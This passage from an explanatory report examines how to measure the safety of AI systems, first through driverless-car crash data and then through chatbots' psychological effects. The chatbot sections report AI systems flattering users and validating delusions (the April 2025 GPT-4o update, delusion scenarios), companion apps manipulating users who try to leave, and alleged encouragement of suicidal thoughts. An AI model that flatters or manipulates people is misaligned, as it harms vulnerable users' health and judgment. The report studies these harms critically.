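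OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". The company told Medical Economics that it built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that the product was still available to only a limited number of users. OpenAI has also said that the Oxford trial used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026).

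OpenAI is right that a single lettered answer is a poor imitation of a conversation, but a conversation wouldn't necessarily be safer. The Oxford participants could have conversations of any length, and they still did worse than the models alone. OpenAI or an independent team would have to run a similar trial with the current product to find out whether conversations with it are safer. Meanwhile, more people are using ChatGPT for health, and in July 2026 OpenAI announced a space in it for sharing medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*).

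### Waymo's crash record

Driving has better evidence from use than health advice, because police, insurers and regulators already count crashes. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
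|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

City streets differ from country roads, so the choice of comparison group matters. Waymo uses police crash records for passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most. It also adjusts for the estimated 32% of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. The other two rows lack this adjustment, so they probably make human drivers look somewhat safer than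 they are.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but outsiders can check much of the data behind them. Operators must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, which publishes the reports. Waymo lists the reports it used, and says that the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted its analysis of the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders still have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

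*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a separate study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. It found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for human drivers of the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage.

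Crashes involving driverless cars injure people less often partly because many of the cars have no passengers to injure. In Jang's analysis, 52% of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. Among comparable crashes, someone was injured in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. When Jang counted only occupied driverless cars, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. That share applies only to injuries once a crash has happened, so it can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82%. Empty cars also can't explain why Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, when human drivers would have done so in about 93.

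### Tesla's claims about driver assistance

Tesla has sold its driver-assistance systems under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". They steer and brake, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. An attentive driver will prevent some crashes that the system would have caused, so Tesla's safety record is the combined result of driver and system and can't show how safely the system would drive alone.

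| | Waymo | Tesla driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is driving | The system alone | The system, with a person supervising |
| Miles | 271.3 million by June 2026 | Billions, by Tesla's count |
| Comparison group | Human drivers on similar streets in the same cities | The American average, and Teslas without the system in use |
| Who holds the data | Crash reports are public; mileage comes from Waymo | Mostly Tesla, which has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential |
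| Peer review | Yes, and outside analyses | None for the quarterly safety figures |

In its safety report for the third quarter of 2025, Tesla counted one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, against an American average of about one for every 700,000 miles. Some of this ninefold difference arises because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Suppose human drivers have 2 crashes per million miles in town and 0.5 on highways, and drive equally far on each, for an average of 1.25. A system that made no difference to safety but did 90% of its miles on highways would have 0.65 crashes per million miles, so its maker could truthfully report 48% fewer crashes per mile than the average driver.

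Tesla may also not know about every crash. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla's data came largely from crashes in which a device such as an airbag had deployed, and that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes to which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system had apparently contributed. It also described a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do.

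In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash that killed a young woman, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla said that the verdict was wrong and that the driver had been speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla replied that no customer had come forward to complain.

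None of this proves that people drive more dangerously with Tesla's systems than without them. A careful driver with a good assistant could well be safer than either alone. To find out, researchers would need Tesla's miles and crashes broken down by type of road, and a comparison group of similar drivers in similar cars.

### How many miles without a death?

Waymo's combined figure for serious injuries and deaths is reassuring, but it doesn't establish the rate of deaths alone. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to the figure that Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used in *Driving to Safety* (2016). By the rule derived earlier, a record without failures supports an upper limit of 3/n on the failure rate, so the required distance is

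n = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Waymo was less than four million miles short of that distance in June and has almost certainly passed it since. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Nothing suggests that the Waymo was to blame, but the crash counts in a comparison that ignores fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. The national average is also a rough standard for city taxis, since it includes country roads and freeways.

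Even a very good system is likely to fail the test. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still average 1.5 deaths in 275 million miles, with only about a 22% chance of none. A regulator that required no deaths over that distance would therefore reject most such fleets, and people would die in crashes that the better system could have prevented. Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so measuring them gives a usable result sooner.

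Showing that a system is dangerous takes much less time than showing that it is safe. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system, in simulation and on a track in Michigan. It showed only six of 14 required skills and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A test like this can keep a dangerous system off the road, but passing it would not prove that a system is as safe as a human driver.

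### What a low crash rate can hide

A car can behave dangerously many times before anyone gets hurt, and a crash rate doesn't include those occasions. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall because its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo told the regulator that it had finished correcting the software on 17 November 2025.

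NHTSA is now examining whether Waymo's software fix worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the new inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix. The regulator hasn't published the total or reached a conclusion, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The fleet has also grown quickly, so a later period would contain more incidents even if each car had become somewhat better.

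*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles at the end of November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled. Waymo's published comparison covers ordinary streets but not freeways, so passengers can't rely on the 95% figure when deciding whether to take one of its taxis on a freeway.

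## How can one tell whether an AI system harms people psychologically?

Nobody counts the people who withdraw from their friends or lose touch with reality while using a chatbot, the way police and insurers count car crashes. The people affected may not notice or complain. A chatbot that is always available, never takes offence and nearly always agrees can comfort someone who is lonely or frightened, but the same qualities can make it easier to avoid friends or a doctor. User ratings may not reveal the harm, because a man who is becoming convinced that his colleagues are spying on him may rate the chatbot highly for agreeing with him when nobody else does.

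User ratings can rise while something else in a person's life gets worse. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 1,364 Americans an AI that agreed with them and others a neutral one. Both groups discussed personal matters with their AI every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable AI felt better after the conversations and found them more helpful, but they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. The difference is small, and they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried three styles of AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one.

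"Psychological harm" covers several problems that need different evidence.

| Harm | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | A user gives up sleep or friends for the chatbot and can't cut down | Standard questionnaires repeated over months; trials in which some people stop using it |
| Manipulation | The chatbot makes a user feel guilty for leaving | Checks of what it writes, and experiments on whether this changes behaviour without benefiting the user |
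| Reinforced delusion | The chatbot agrees that strangers are sending a user coded messages | Long test conversations scored by clinicians; chat records compared with medical histories |
| Failure in a crisis | The chatbot misses a suicidal user's meaning or discourages them from telling anyone | Repeated tests with short and long conversations; records of real incidents |

Most trials measure loneliness, but that measure can miss these harms. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", users of AI companions who reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) raises the possibility that someone could lose the habit of dealing with people long before feeling lonely.

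### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test comparing the reactions of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

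OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the users' approval and launched the update. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg example in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

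An A/B test can easily miss such a problem. If 1,000 people try a new version and the share who click "thumbs up" rises from 70% to 75%, the company sees an improvement. Five of those people may have become surer of a delusion, but if they all clicked "thumbs up", they count as successes. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward in training. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

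OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let volunteers try some updates early. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes the new scores, but they can't easily find out whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch. OpenAI didn't publish an estimate of how many people the update had harmed, so the case is better evidence of weaknesses in testing than of how much harm the update did.

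### One message or a long conversation

In the simplest crisis test, researchers send a chatbot a single message and clinicians judge the reply. In 2025, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky it would be to answer each question. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, but their replies to questions of intermediate risk were inconsistent. In one of the tests described earlier, from 2026, GPT-5 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies. In another, ChatGPT Health's crisis banner disappeared when a suicidal patient's message included normal laboratory results.

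These tests are easy to repeat, and a chatbot that fails them is clearly unsafe. But real users may mention their despair only after hours of conversation about something else. If a safeguard works for 99.5% of replies and its failures are independent, a conversation with 200 risky moments has about a 37% chance of having no failures.

Safeguards can also weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training could degrade. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentioned suicide, but much later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

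Researchers can test longer exchanges with scripted users. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues tested eight models on 16 scenarios, each with 12 messages from a user whose delusion was growing. The models tended to go along with the delusion, and they suggested help or caution in only about a third of the replies where it was appropriate. They did worse when the user only hinted at the problem. Twelve messages is short compared with the weeks of conversation described in some lawsuits, and a script can't react to the chatbot as a person would.

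In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, based on a test the company designed and graded itself. When it asked mental health experts to score replies, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so such a reliability figure depends partly on who scores the replies.

A problem that is rare among users can still affect many people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people. The estimate is based on patterns in messages, not clinical examinations, so it can't show how many of these people were unwell or whether ChatGPT was the cause.

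### Trials that last for weeks

Researchers have to follow real users to find out whether chatbots change how people feel. In one of the best-known trials, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence (such as distress at being without the chatbot) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that does harm). Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial couldn't show whether people would have been better off without one.

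Later researchers made different comparisons. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal activity to make it act more like a friend or less like one. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants.

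| Trial | People and length | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981, four weeks | Text and voice versions of ChatGPT, and different topics | Small differences between versions; people who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028, four weeks | AI that sought a relationship and AI that avoided one | More attachment, but no difference in emotional or social health |
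| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364, three weeks | Agreeable AI and neutral AI | Slightly lower satisfaction with real social life |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625, two weeks | Stopping AI for 14 days and for one day | Slightly less loneliness; no clear change in mood |

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a version of ChatGPT and a type of conversation, but participants decided how long to chat beyond the minimum. The link the trial found between heavy use and loneliness is therefore only a correlation.

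Kirk and colleagues' results give developers a reason to distrust first impressions. After one conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking AI 11 points more engaging than the other AI on a 100-point scale, but after 20 conversations the gap was four points. People with the relationship-seeking AI were also more attached to it, scoring about six points higher on a measure of sadness when conversations ended, though being sad to lose something isn't an illness. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. Some of this is probably random variation, since 13.8% showed the reverse pattern.

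Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring the effects of everyday use. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The difference remained two weeks later. Participants who gave up AI also met more people, and some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. Most had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so a chatbot might reduce human contact even when people don't use it for companionship.

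But everyone in that trial knew which group they were in, and those who stopped using AI for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus. About 26% of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the others. The researchers adjusted for this, but an effect this small could still partly reflect differences between those who stayed and those who left. Loneliness also fell no further among people who had used AI for more hours a day, which makes it harder to attribute loneliness to heavy use alone.

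A trial that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness. A simple comparison would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations.

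### Are lonely people using AI, or is AI making people lonely?

In November 2026, the pollster Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Gallup's researchers said they couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI, AI affected their social lives, or something else explained the link.

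An invented example shows how misleading the link between AI companion use and loneliness could be. In a group of 1,000 young people, 300 are lonely. Half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, as do 180 of the other 700, for a total of 330 users. If the companion has no effect, 45% of users are lonely, compared with 22% of non-users. If it instead makes 30 of the lonely users no longer lonely, the share of lonely users falls to 36%. That is still far above the share among non-users, so a survey would make a helpful product look harmful. A harmful product could produce the same percentages if fewer lonely people had tried it.

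Researchers can learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly than by surveying them once, because they can see which change came first. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a study of more than 2,000 people over 12 months, under a headline warning that chatbots "will just make you lonelier". Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026) reports that the relationship ran both ways. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness later, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more. The researchers also recorded major life events, but they still can't rule out every other cause, such as a slowly worsening depression that leads to both loneliness and chatbot use.

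### Apps that discourage goodbyes

Manipulation is easier to study than loneliness because researchers can read what the chatbot wrote. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user of six companion apps and say goodbye to each 200 times. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of the farewells, for instance by acting hurt or refusing to let the user go. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz and 31% for Replika. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never replied manipulatively.

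The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. People who got an ordinary farewell then sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed for another 16 seconds. When the chatbot instead hinted that it had one more thing to tell them, people sent 3.60 more messages and stayed for another 98 seconds. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed, and anger helped explain why people answered the more controlling replies. Enjoyment did not help explain either response. Among the people whose later messages the researchers read, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

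The experiment shows that a chatbot can keep people talking after they have decided to stop, without their enjoying it more. An extra minute and a half is a small loss, and the experiment didn't measure lasting harm. A company that measured success by time spent in the app would count the extra time as an improvement. It might eventually lose users, though, because in a further experiment manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app.

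### Support, therapy and the evidence for them

Chatbots can also help people, many of whom would probably go untreated otherwise. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) quotes a researcher's estimate that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety. The trial tested Therabot, which a Dartmouth team had been developing since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. The team randomly assigned 210 people with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to two groups. One group of 106 got access to Therabot, and the other 104 people waited.

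Dartmouth reported that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people with depression who used the chatbot Therabot. Part of that improvement would have happened anyway. After eight weeks, scores on a 27-point depression scale had fallen by 7.9 points among Therabot users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, so the chatbot accounted for about 3.7 points, which is still a substantial benefit.

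Staff reviewed Therabot's conversations and stood ready to step in if a patient was in danger or the software responded badly. The trial therefore tested a chatbot under human supervision, which someone who downloads an app at home doesn't have. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

In a smaller trial, *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a specialised therapy chatbot, with ChatGPT and with no chatbot in 147 people who weren't receiving psychiatric treatment. After three weeks, both chatbots had reduced scores on one depression questionnaire by nearly half a standard deviation compared with no chatbot. Neither had a clear effect on a second depression questionnaire, anxiety or wellbeing, and ChatMind did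 no better than ChatGPT. The trial was too small to rule out a modest difference between the two chatbots, and it can't show which would be safer in a crisis.

Larger analyses suggest smaller benefits. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* reports a pooled analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. With an effect of 0.26, about 60% of chatbot users would be less depressed than the average person in the comparison group.

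A company that markets an AI companion as emotional support can't cite these results as evidence for its own product, because they apply only to the products and patients studied. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues as saying that existing companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". In a survey by Imagining the Digital Future (2026), many companion users said they got comfort, confidence and good advice, but more than a third said their companion agreed with them too much.

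Research papers can also overstate the evidence. *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 305 adults who had chosen to use a mental health chatbot. People often seek help when they feel worst and then recover somewhat, so the participants' improvement can't be credited to the chatbot without a randomly chosen comparison group. The study was also too small to establish safety, because even if none of the 305 had suffered a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

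### Lawsuits and American rules

Lawsuits may reveal rare harms that experiments miss. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show how the rest of the conversations affected him.

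Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or delusions. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) cites news coverage of these claims. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings. Families had also sued Character.AI, a companion company, over harm to teenagers, including deaths. Character.AI said it took users' safety seriously, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026, it and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases, so no trial decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

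Lawsuits can reveal complete chat records, which few researchers see. But they can't show how common a harm is, because lawyers choose the worst cases. About 9 people in 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year, so roughly 70,000 such deaths would be expected each year among ChatGPT's 800 million users even if it had no effect. The total alone wouldn't show whether ChatGPT had caused some deaths or prevented others, so courts have to examine what happened in each case.

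Several American states now regulate these products directly:

| State law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, on AI therapy | Since August 2025 | Nobody may offer therapy by AI without a licensed professional conducting it; fines of up to $10,000 per violation |
| New York, on AI companions | Since November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human |
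| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Since January 2026 | Publish a procedure for handling suicidal users; give minors extra protection; report to the state every year from July 2027 |

The Illinois law depends largely on whether a company offers its product as therapy. A general chatbot that isn't offered as therapy may fall outside the law, even if people use it for the same purpose and, as in Kuta and colleagues' trial, get similar results. California's law covers more of what companions do and lets people sue if a violation injures them. Its annual reports will include the number of times a company referred users to crisis services. That number could rise because of better detection, more users or more people in distress, so the state would also need to know how many suicidal users the chatbot missed and whether those it referred got help.
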